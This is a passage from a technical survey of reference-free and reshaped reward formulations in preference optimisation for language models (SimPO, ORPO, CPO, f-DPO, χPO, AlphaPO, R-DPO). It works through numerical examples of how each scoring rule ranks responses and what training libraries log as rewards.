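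They describe the contrast as one between absolute and relative rewards, because DPO's optimal reward, unlike NCA's, can shift by any function of the prompt. For an actual language model the contrast is narrower. Only one reward in each family of equivalent rewards has log-ratio form, so DPO's log-ratio would be just as fixed as NCA's at a perfect optimum over all possible responses. In training, DPO's log-ratio can still shift because the data contain only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair and shift the lost probability to text that no rater has seen.

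## Rewards without a reference model: SimPO and ORPO

SimPO and ORPO, unlike DPO, IPO and KTO, use no reference model. They score a response by the trained model's probabilities, averaged over the tokens. This score takes less compute but is harder to interpret as a reward, because neither method is derived from a reward-maximisation problem. One can construct such a problem for SimPO afterwards, but its solution is not a desirable model. The ORPO paper does not present its score as a reward.

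### SimPO's score and loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward of a response as

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the average log-likelihood multiplied by β. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − γ),

where γ > 0 is a target margin. Suppose the preferred response has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected one −1.0. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, the values Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama 3 models, the scores are −1.25 and −2.5. The difference of 1.25 falls short of the margin, so the loss is 0.77, although the ranking is already correct. Without the margin it would be 0.25.

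In SimPO's four main settings, β was 2.0 or 2.5 and γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. The margin in average log-likelihood is γ/β, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.8. A gap of 0.8 means a typical token of the preferred response is 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

Meng and colleagues compare γ to the target in IPO. The resemblance is limited, because IPO's loss rises again once the reward margin passes its target, while SimPO's keeps falling. They also note that Bradley–Terry models of sport contain a similar term for home advantage. But the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO always subtracts γ from the score of whichever response the raters preferred. The formula is therefore no longer a consistent model of choice. If two responses have equal scores and γ is 1.4, each beats the other with probability 0.20, so the two probabilities sum to 0.40 instead of 1.

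The margin also changes what a difference in reward means. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward difference that minimises the expected loss is 0.41 without a margin and 0.96 with γ = 1.4. For an 80% majority, the values are 1.39 and 2.52. The response most raters prefer still gets the higher reward, but the reward differences no longer estimate differences in Bradley–Terry strength. After training, γ is not used to score responses.

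### Matching what generation favours

One reason to drop the reference model is to save time and memory. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less running time and 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO. These savings are a weak reason, because developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training starts. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) does this and reports a negligible effect on memory and speed.

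Their main argument is that a model generates text without using a reference model. They therefore want the reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-likelihood. To show that DPO's reward does not match it, they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated answers. Among the training pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood in almost half. Across all the training pairs, the preferred response had the higher average log-likelihood only about 50% of the time.

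SimPO removes this disagreement by definition, because its reward is the average log-likelihood times a constant. The resulting agreement is not evidence that the model ranks more pairs the way the raters did.

Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best, commonly ranks them by average log-likelihood. But chatbots usually sample one token at a time, which involves no averaging over length. Meng and colleagues also sampled when they tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a stronger model judges the answers. Suppose response A has 200 tokens and an average log-likelihood of −0.5, while response B has 100 tokens and an average of −0.8. SimPO ranks A higher, but the log-probability of the whole response is −100 for A and −80 for B, so a model that samples will write exactly B nearly 500 million times as often as exactly A.

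That comparison is a little unfair to SimPO, because there are far more possible texts of 200 tokens than of 100, and users don't care about one exact string. The average log-probability per token is a reasonable measure of how typical a text is of the model's writing, but the claim that it matches generation is only loosely true.

### Removing the length effect

The simplest score without a reference model would be log π_θ(y|x), which tends to be lower for longer responses. When the preferred response is longer, training has to raise its token probabilities a lot before its total log-probability exceeds that of the other response. When the preferred response is shorter, its total is often higher from the start, and the loss changes the model little. The model therefore learns to give high probabilities to the tokens of long responses in general.

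Meng and colleagues observed this when they removed the division by length from SimPO. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and length was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO. When the preferred response in a training pair was shorter, the model trained without the division gave the rejected response a higher average log-likelihood. That model tended to write long, repetitive answers, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary SimPO.

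Dividing by length doesn't require dropping the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a language model trained with DPO on the mean log-ratio per token, with β = 5, for the same reason: a sum over tokens mixes length with quality. Meng and colleagues also tried this combination:

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
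| DPO divided by length | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

On Mistral-Base, where the preference data had a strong length bias, dividing DPO's reward by length closed almost the whole gap to SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct, where preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths, the same change made DPO worse. Removing the length effect can therefore explain SimPO's advantage on Mistral-Base but not on Mistral-Instruct. Both comparisons measure only how well the models write.

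### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

*AlphaDPO* (2024) presents a theorem that SimPO is a special case of DPO in which the reference model is a uniform distribution. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), Huang, Wu and colleagues similarly describe SimPO's reward as a length-normalised special case of DPO's.

The algebra is short. Take a reference model that gives each of V possible tokens the probability 1/V, whatever came before. The log-probability of a response is then −|y| log V, and its log-ratio reward is

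β log π_θ(y|x) + β|y| log V.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log V is 11.5, so each extra token adds 11.5β to the reward through the second term and usually subtracts only about β through the first. Without length normalisation, a uniform reference therefore almost always gives the longer response a higher reward. Dividing by |y| turns the reward into β times the average log-likelihood, plus β log V. Since β log V is the same for every response, it cancels within a pair and leaves SimPO's score.

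The equivalence requires both the division by length and the uniform reference, and it produces a margin of zero. To obtain a positive γ, the proof in *AlphaDPO* uses uniform distributions over different subsets of the vocabulary for the preferred and the rejected response. For the Llama 3 values above, where γ/β is 0.56, the preferred response's subset would need 57% as many tokens as the rejected one's. No reference model can do this, because its distribution would have to depend on which response the raters went on to prefer. The uniform-reference reading therefore explains SimPO's score but not the margin in its loss.

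Meng and colleagues offer a comparison that covers the margin too. One can rewrite the DPO loss as

−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ_ref),

where γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x). In this form, DPO compares summed log-likelihoods, and the reference model supplies a different margin for each pair. If the reference already favours the preferred response, the trained model has to favour it by more. SimPO replaces these margins with a single constant and the sums with averages.

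### Which problem does a SimPO model solve?

DPO's reward is a reward in the ordinary sense because the model it belongs to is the best solution to a reward-maximisation problem. To check whether the same is true of SimPO, solve its formula for the model:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(|y| r(x,y)/β).

The obvious candidate is the RLHF problem with a reference that treats all responses alike. The KL penalty then becomes a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which is high when a model spreads its probability widely:

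maximise over π: E[R(x,y)] + β × entropy of π.

This is maximum entropy RLHF, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) discusses SimPO in this setting. The solution is proportional to exp(R/β), so a SimPO model solves the problem if R is |y| times r. The reward being maximised, R, is then different from r, the reward that SimPO fits to the raters' choices. In DPO, the two are the same. R and r can rank responses differently. With β = 2, the 200-token response A from the earlier example has r = −1.0 and the 100-token response B has r = −1.6, so A is better according to r. But R is −200 for A and −160 for B, so B is better according to R.

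Changing the entropy bonus removes the conflict. Consider

maximise over π: E[r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + β/|y|].

Set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, and use a constant c(x) to make the probabilities add up to one. The result is

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + c(x).

This is SimPO's reward plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels within a pair as DPO's does. SimPO's formula is therefore exact for an optimization problem that adds two bonuses to the reward, one for entropy per token and a small one for brevity. The brevity bonus is 0.01 for a response of 200 tokens when β is 2.

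Some papers already write SimPO's reward with a term of this kind. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds DPO's β log Z(x), and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also includes a partition function. The term does not change the loss, but in a SimPO model it multiplies a response's probability by exp(−|y|c(x)/β), which depends on the response's length, whereas Z(x) in DPO divides every response's probability by the same number.

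A suitable problem is easy to find, because a similar construction works for almost any score that rises with a response's probability, just as every model is optimal for its own log-ratio. The problem also has to be worth solving, and it is doubtful that this one is. Suppose that raters consider all possible responses to a prompt equally good, so that r is constant. DPO's best model is then the reference model. SimPO's best model chooses every token at random from the whole vocabulary, because only the bonuses are left to maximise. For the best model to write readable text instead, the reward would have to favour such text over random tokens by about 20 points at β = 2. Preference data cannot teach this, since nobody asks raters to judge random tokens.

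In practice, SimPO models write fluently because training starts from a fluent model and stays fairly close to it. The starting model therefore has much of the effect that the reference model has in DPO, even though it is absent from SimPO's formula. Meng and colleagues found a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They caution that, without an explicit penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, and they acknowledge that SimPO needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

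### ORPO: imitation plus an odds ratio

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset and found that the rejected responses also became more probable. The standard loss raises the probability of the example's tokens but does not penalise rejected responses. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds this penalty so that a single stage of training covers both imitation and preferences.

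The method first converts the average log-likelihood back into a number between 0 and 1:

P_θ(y|x) = exp((1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x))

odds_θ(y|x) = P_θ(y|x) / (1 − P_θ(y|x))

The loss for a pair is then

−log P_θ(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds_θ(y_w|x) − log odds_θ(y_l|x)).

The first term is the supervised one. The second compares the two responses, and λ sets its weight.

Hong and colleagues explain that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not to produce it. This would be true if P were the probability of the response, but P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A response of 200 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −0.5 has a P of 0.61, while its actual probability is e^(−100). The odds are best understood as a rescaling of the average log-likelihood:

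| Average log-likelihood | P | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 9.51 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.58 | −0.54 |
| −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −1.85 |

If the preferred response has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected one −1.0, the difference in log-odds is 0.97 and the comparison term is 0.32 before weighting. Log-odds always rise with the average log-likelihood, so for a given model ORPO's formula ranks responses exactly as SimPO's does, but the spacing between scores differs. Raising the average from −0.5 to −0.1 adds 1.82 to the log-odds, while the larger increase from −1.0 to −0.5 adds only 0.97.

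### Why odds and not a probability ratio

A simpler comparison term is log P_θ(y_w|x) − log P_θ(y_l|x), the log of a probability ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too strongly. P cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed zero. If the preferred response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, raising every token's probability to 1 would add only 0.5 to the difference, and any larger gain has to come from making the rejected response less probable.

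Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the preferred response's P from 0.61 to 0.95 lifts its log-odds from 0.43 to 2.94, which brings the difference to about 3.5 without any change to the rejected response. Hong and colleagues consider this important for ORPO because the comparison term acts while the model is still learning the domain, and pushing down the rejected tokens too hard at that stage could damage its output.

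The ORPO paper supports its choice of the odds ratio over the probability ratio with a simulation and a training run. In the simulation, log-odds differences between 50,000 random pairs of probabilities spread over a wider range than log-probability differences, so with the odds ratio a moderate contrast between two probabilities is enough for a low loss. In the training run, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio they did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

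Part of this comes from scale. The simulation multiplied the log-probability difference by 0.2 or 1.0, while SimPO multiplies the same quantity by 2 or more. At β = 2.5, a gap of 1.2 between two averages becomes a difference of 3. A larger multiplier could have achieved some of what Hong and colleagues credit to the odds. But the odds have no upper limit, and no multiplier can remove the upper limit on log-probability.

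The same effect appears in the gradient, where the odds multiply each response's contribution by 1/(1 − P). This factor is 1.6 when P is 0.37, 2.5 when P is 0.61 and 20 when P is 0.95. Hong and colleagues write at one point that it strengthens the gradient when the likelihood is low, but in their formula it grows as the likelihood rises.

### What the supervised term does to the score

SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. ORPO's supervised term removes this invariance because it favors a high average log-likelihood for the preferred response, regardless of the rejected response's likelihood. The supervised term can also raise the scores of rejected responses that resemble preferred ones, as happened in the experiment that fine-tuned on preferred responses.

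At the settings Hong and colleagues used, the supervised term dominates. They set λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B. If the average token log-probability is −0.5 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one, a small increase in the preferred response's average lowers the loss by 1.07 times that increase, of which the supervised term contributes 1.00. An equal decrease in the rejected response's average lowers the loss by only 0.04 times that decrease. The ORPO score from a model trained this way therefore mostly measures how closely a text resembles the preferred responses, with a small correction for what distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

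Hong and colleagues tested three values of λ on Mistral-7B:

- At 0.1, the preferred and rejected responses kept similar average log-probabilities, and the rejected ones did not become less probable.
- At 0.5, the preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable.
- At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them grew.

The last result is likelihood displacement, so the supervised term doesn't always prevent it.

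When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### What training libraries log as "rewards"

Hong and colleagues do not claim that their log-odds are a reward. The rewards they report come from separate reward models, which they trained for reinforcement learning and for judging the finished models' answers. The software used to train with ORPO still produces charts labelled "rewards".

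TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, logs the reward for preferred responses as their mean log-probability under the trained model, multiplied by a constant called beta, according to its *ORPO Trainer* page. The log-odds difference used in the loss appears under a different name. A version of the *TRL documentation* that places the trainer in an experimental module keeps these definitions. EasyDeL, another library, also computes ORPO's rewards from log-probabilities, and its beta scales both the loss and the rewards.

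The logged rewards therefore depend on beta as well as on the model. ORPO's formula for the odds requires log-probabilities averaged per token. If two responses have averages of −0.5 and −1.0 and beta is 0.1, their logged rewards are −0.05 and −0.10. These rewards differ by 0.05, although the log-odds differ by 0.97. Setting beta to 1.0 would multiply the logged difference by ten even if the model were identical. The logged accuracy would not change, since it depends only on which response scores higher.

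The same label means something else under DPO. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asks why the reward for preferred responses has risen to 15 while the reward for rejected ones has fallen to −35. According to the reply, these rewards are scaled differences between the model's log-probabilities and the reference model's. DPO's logged rewards start at zero and can take either sign, while ORPO's are log-probabilities and so never rise above zero. A developer therefore can't tell which method worked better by comparing their reward charts.

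A rising reward margin does not always mean that an ORPO model is writing better responses, although Hugging Face advises users that it does. In the run with λ = 1.0, the margin grew while the preferred responses became less probable. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the resulting model did better than the λ = 0.1 model on roleplay and the humanities but worse on mathematics, reasoning and information extraction.

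### CPO and SLiC-HF

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and SLiC-HF also do without a reference model, but they compare summed log-likelihoods. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces CPO for machine translation and applies DPO's logistic loss to β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x). SLiC-HF adds a penalty only when the difference in log-likelihood is smaller than a fixed δ. Both include a supervised term for the preferred response, and *RainbowPO* (2024) groups ORPO with CPO for this reason, although ORPO also divides by length. The summed score keeps the length effect that SimPO removes, but it has a more natural derivation than SimPO's length-averaged score because it is the exact reward for the maximum entropy problem above.

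CPO's justification for dropping the reference model is a theorem. If the reference were an ideal model of the preferred responses, the loss with a uniform reference would be an upper bound on DPO's loss, up to a constant. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* still calls the step an ad hoc modification. The theorem relates the losses but does not show that the scores agree. A model that matched the ideal reference would give every response a DPO reward of zero, but its summed log-likelihoods would still differ between responses.

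### Are these scores only training devices?

One view is that these scores are useful for training a model but have no meaning afterwards. Meng and colleagues chose theirs for practical reasons, and Hong and colleagues never called theirs a reward. Unlike the log-ratio, the average log-likelihood differs between responses even before preference training. It is high for predictable text and low for rare names or unusual phrasing, regardless of which raters prefer.

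Yoon and colleagues provide some support for this view. Their version of SimPO averages only over tokens that the model considers less probable than the average for that response, and they report better results on chat benchmarks than with all tokens. If a different average trains a better model, SimPO's is not special. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) go further and design preference losses with no implicit reward, because they trace several flaws of DPO and IPO to the way those losses derive a reward from the model. Their proofs concern losses with a reference model, so they do not count directly against SimPO or ORPO. But their new losses show that a preference loss can exist without a reward interpretation, so finding a score inside a loss is no evidence that the score works as a reward.

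SimPO's training acts on the score directly. Its loss falls only when the preferred response gains average log-likelihood relative to the rejected one, and a model that generalises should carry some of that change over to new pairs. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO's reward formula to the same training pairs before and after training and found that the margins had grown, whatever the difference in length between the responses. They also report higher reward accuracy than DPO's on held-out pairs. As they raised γ, this accuracy kept improving even after the quality of the model's own answers had begun to fall, which suggests that the score is not just a by-product of training the model to write better answers.

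The reply is partly convincing. A trained model's likelihood contains information about preferences, but it also reflects the starting model's likelihood, which can outweigh what training added, as in the two-answer example in the first section. Separating the two requires the starting model's probabilities, and therefore a reference model.

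## Which differences between the rewards can change a ranking

The rewards differ in their constants, margins and shape, and in whether they use a reference model and whether they divide by length. Most of these differences cannot change which of two responses scores higher. For a fixed prompt and trained model, suppose a formula gives each response a score s. Replacing s with g(s) keeps the order if g is strictly increasing, meaning a larger s always gives a larger g(s). Reward accuracy also stays the same, because it depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

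### Constants, margins and rescaling

Multiplying every score by β doesn't change the ranking, because β is positive. Neither does adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so β log Z(x) and KTO's zero point don't affect how those responses are ranked. ORPO's log-odds increase with the average log-likelihood, so they rank responses in the same order as SimPO's reward.

SimPO's target margin γ does not affect the ranking of a new pair because it depends on the raters' label, which the pair does not have. An extra term can affect a ranking only if it can be computed from the response itself.

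The transformation also has to act on the finished score, because applying an increasing function such as the logarithm to each token before summing can change the ranking. For example, suppose one response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has two with 0.9 and 0.2. Adding the log probabilities ranks the first response higher, since its probability is 0.25 against 0.18, but adding the probabilities themselves ranks the second higher, at 1.1 against 1.0.

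DPO, IPO and KTO therefore share one scoring rule. Distill DPO, another loss in the framework of Sun and colleagues, also uses this rule, and trains the reward margin to match that of a separate reward model. For a single model, DPO's reward and IPO's reward give the same ranking. If a DPO-trained model and an IPO-trained model differ in reward accuracy, it is because training produced two different models. SimPO's and ORPO's rewards also give the same ranking as each other for a single model, so a difference in reward accuracy between models trained with them has the same cause.

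### Four scoring rules

The two remaining choices that can change a ranking are whether to subtract the reference model's log-probability and whether to divide by the number of tokens. Together they give four scoring rules.

RRHF, a ranking loss in Meng and colleagues' comparison, also uses the average log-likelihood. Its ranking term penalises a pair only when the rejected response has the higher average. N-DPO, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, applies DPO's loss to the average log-ratio and adds a penalty when the pair's length-adjusted combined probability moves away from its value under the reference model.

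The four rules disagree on how to rank the following two responses to one prompt. Response A has 10 tokens, with a log-probability of −12 under the trained model and −15 under the reference. Response B has 20 tokens, with log-probabilities of −18 and −22.

| Scoring rule | Formula | Losses that use it | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio | log π_θ − log π_ref | DPO, cDPO, IPO, KTO, BCO, NCA | 3 | 4 | B |
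| Average log-ratio | (log π_θ − log π_ref) / length | Length-normalised DPO, N-DPO | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Summed log-likelihood | log π_θ | CPO, SLiC-HF | −12 | −18 | A |
| Average log-likelihood | log π_θ / length | SimPO, ORPO, RRHF | −1.2 | −0.9 | B |

ORPO's log-odds are about −0.84 for A and −0.38 for B, so they rank B first, as the last row does. The summed log-ratio and the average log-likelihood also both rank B first, but this is a coincidence of the numbers, since the two rules differ both in whether they use a reference model and in whether they sum or average over tokens.

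The table classifies losses by the score they compare, regardless of their other terms. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also adds its penalty to SimPO. The resulting method, N-SimPO, needs a reference model during training, but its score is still SimPO's average log-likelihood. The term "reference-free" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it describes training or scoring.

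### Where the rules part company

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability makes the reward measure how much probability a response has gained instead of how probable it is. The trained model's log-probability is 6 lower for B than for A, but the reference model's was 7 lower, so the summed log-ratio favours B by 1. Per token, the trained model's log-probability is 0.3 higher for B, but the reference model's was 0.4 higher, so the average log-ratio favours A by 0.1. The two summed rules must rank the responses the same way if the reference model gives both the same total log-probability, and so must the two averaged rules if it gives both the same average.

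Dividing by length does not change the order of two equally long responses. When the lengths differ, division shrinks the longer response's score by a larger factor, which hurts that response relative to the shorter one if the scores are positive and helps it if they are negative. Log-likelihoods are never positive, so division always helps the longer response. Log-ratios can have either sign. With log-ratios of 3 and 4, as in the table, division hurts the longer response. With −3 for A and −4 for B, A has the higher sum, but B has the higher average (−0.20 against −0.30). Negative log-ratios are common in practice because likelihood displacement lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

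This is a problem for anyone who trains with ordinary DPO and then divides by length when scoring, because DPO's loss ignores any shift that both log-ratios in a pair share. Subtracting 7 from both log-ratios in the example gives −4 for A and −3 for B. The summed log-ratio still favours B by 1, but the averages are now −0.40 and −0.15, so the average log-ratio now favours B instead of A. A loss that compares averages during training at least responds to such a shift, and N-DPO's penalty is meant to limit the shift.

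### Rewards with a different shape

Several methods keep the ratio or the average likelihood and replace the logarithm with another function. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, start from the RLHF objective and replace the KL penalty with an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL divergence is the case f(u) = u log u. They call the resulting method f-DPO.

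The reward formula follows from a marginal argument. Giving a response slightly more probability adds r(x,y) to the expected reward and costs βf′(u) in penalty, where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum, r(x,y) − βf′(u) must be equal for all responses with positive probability, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would improve the objective. Hence

r(x,y) = βf′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

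Because f is convex, its derivative f′ never decreases. Wang and colleagues' theorem also requires f′ to be invertible, so f′ is strictly increasing. Every reward the theorem covers therefore ranks responses exactly as DPO's log-ratio does.

The ratio is e³ ≈ 20.1 for A and e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for B. The following table gives the scores with β = 1 and constants left out. The last row is chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), explained below.

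| Penalty | Score | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 1.554 | 1.729 | 0.176 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.030 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −0.050 | −0.018 | 0.031 |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | u + log u | 23.1 | 58.6 | 35.5 |

B ranks first in every row, but the reward differences range from 0.03 to 35.5. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 0.03 means that raters are almost evenly split, and a difference of 35.5 means that they are practically unanimous.

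The theorem doesn't cover two familiar divergences, total variation and chi-squared. For total variation, f′ is −½ when u is below 1 and ½ when it is above. Used as a score, f′ would tie A and B with each other and with every other response that has gained probability. For chi-squared, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), which is strictly increasing, so it keeps A and B in the right order. But the optimal model can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. These responses all have u = 0 and get the same score, even if their true rewards differ.

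*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem by penalising both divergences at once, which gives χPO's reward of β(u + log u). The logarithm falls without limit as u approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability. The paper proves that the function is strictly increasing. The loss also clips the difference between two rewards to a fixed range, which cannot reverse a pair because a positive difference stays positive. Clipping each reward separately could create ties, since with a cap of 10, A and B would both score 10.

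Two losses based on the same divergence can differ in whether their scores produce ties. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of losses that estimate a divergence between preferred and rejected responses. Each loss passes the log-ratio reward r through an increasing link function. The link for total variation is half the logistic function, ½σ(r), which rises smoothly and creates no ties, unlike the step that total variation produces in f-DPO. One can also score responses directly with the log-ratio, without applying the link.

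AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward in the same way. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, take the function from the α-divergence and apply it to P, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

r(x,y) = β(1 − P^(−α))/α.

As α approaches zero, this becomes β log P, which is SimPO's reward. For any α, the derivative of the reward with respect to P is βP^(−α−1), which is positive, so the reward always ranks responses in the same order as SimPO's. With β = 1, A and B score −2.32 and −1.46 at α = 1, and −0.70 and −0.59 at α = −1. B scores higher in both cases, as it does under the average log-likelihood.

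f-DPO restricts α to values between 0 and 1, apart from the KL limits at either end, while AlphaPO allows any value. Gupta and colleagues list this as an advantage. It is a practical one, but AlphaPO has this freedom because it does not derive its reward from a penalised objective, so there is no such derivation to break.

### R-DPO's length term

R-DPO is different, because it adds something that the log-ratio does not determine. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to stop DPO models from writing ever longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long. They subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens, and then follow DPO's derivation. The result is

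r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

The penalty on length has become a bonus in r, which represents what the raters like, including any preference for long answers. The bonus accounts for that preference separately from the log-ratio, so the model learns less of it.

Two responses with the same log-ratio get different rewards if their lengths differ, so no function of the log-ratio can reproduce R-DPO's reward. Add a response C to the example, with 50 tokens and a log-ratio of 2, and let α be 0.01, a value that Park and colleagues used for dialogue:

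| | Tokens | Log-ratio | R-DPO reward, β = 0.1 | R-DPO reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

C ranks last by log-ratio. Under R-DPO's reward, it ranks first at β = 0.1 and last at β = 0.5. β can change the ranking here because it multiplies the log-ratio but not the length term, so it determines how many tokens are worth one unit of log-ratio.

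An R-DPO model therefore has two candidate rewards. The full formula predicts what raters would choose, including their length bias. The log-ratio alone equals that reward minus α|y|, up to a constant for the prompt, so it is the better choice for discounting length. Park and colleagues also suggest interpreting the length term as a per-example learning rate that gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred response is shorter. Under that interpretation, the term is used only in training and the log-ratio is the reward. Both interpretations fit the same loss, so anyone reporting an R-DPO model's reward accuracy needs to state which score they used.

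The method controlled length successfully. Park and colleagues compared models trained with the length term and a low β to plain DPO models trained with β = 0.5 whose answers had a similar average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length term improved win rates by nearly 20% on the dialogue data and nearly 15% on a summarisation dataset.

### What shape does during training

The shape of the reward function affects which model training produces, although it cannot reorder a fixed model's scores. A loss changes a response's log-probability in proportion to the slope of the reward. For DPO, the slope with respect to the log-ratio is β everywhere. For forward KL it is β/u, where u is the ratio, so it shrinks as a response gains probability and grows as it loses probability. For χPO it is β(1 + u), which grows as a response gains probability and shrinks as it loses probability.

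The same β can leave models trained with forward KL and DPO at very different distances from the reference. The forward KL reward starts at −β, when u is 1, and can never exceed zero. With β = 0.1, making the preferred response more probable can therefore add at most 0.1 to the reward margin, and any further gain has to come from the rejected response. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, a margin of 1 requires the rejected one to fall to an eleventh of its reference probability. Under DPO, it would have to fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

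Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences with each penalty. Accuracy was 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon, 57.4% to 61.7% with three α-divergences, and 54.3% with forward KL. An increasing transformation of one model's scores would not change its accuracy, so the spread must come from differences between the trained models. The order was roughly reversed for variety, with forward KL producing the most varied answers. Some of the gap in accuracy may reflect how far each model moved during training, which a different β might have changed.

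In AlphaPO, the slope of the reward with respect to the average log-likelihood is βP^(−α). A positive α therefore gives more weight to the less probable response in a pair, and a negative α gives more weight to the more probable one. The overall size of the update also depends on whether the pair is already in the right order. Gupta and colleagues work out the gradient for two one-token responses with log-probabilities of −1 and −2:

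| α | Preferred response is the more probable | Preferred response is the less probable |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.77 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383.34 |

At α = 2, a pair has almost no effect on training once it is ordered correctly, but a very large effect while it is ordered incorrectly. At α = −2, it has little effect in either case.

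The slopes also help to explain likelihood displacement. The loss pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, but both depend on the same parameters, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also lower the preferred one's. For training on a single pair in very small steps, Gupta and colleagues prove that the preferred response gains probability if the reward's slope at the preferred response, divided by its slope at the rejected one, exceeds a threshold that depends on how strongly the two responses' gradients overlap. Raising α increases this ratio when the preferred response has the lower average log-likelihood and decreases it when the preferred response has the higher one, so no single α is best for every pair. In their training runs, displacement was largest when α was near zero and smaller when α was far from zero in either direction.

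A slightly positive α gave the best answers. On AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from SimPO's 42.1% to 45.4%. For a Gemma 2 model, that rate rose only from 73.7% to 74.1%, and the unadjusted win rate fell. Gupta and colleagues tuned α separately for each model, and having an extra setting to tune is itself an advantage.

They also point out that Wang and colleagues found no α better than zero, and they attribute the difference to length normalisation. The two papers used different data and measures, so the comparison is loose, but the arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. A whole response can easily have a log-ratio of −20 or 20. With α = 0.5, f-DPO's term u^(−α) is then about 22,000 or 0.00005, so its reward is extremely steep at one end and flat at the other. For average log-likelihoods between −0.5 and −2, AlphaPO's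 term P^(−α) only ranges from 1.3 to 2.7, so the same α bends its reward much less.

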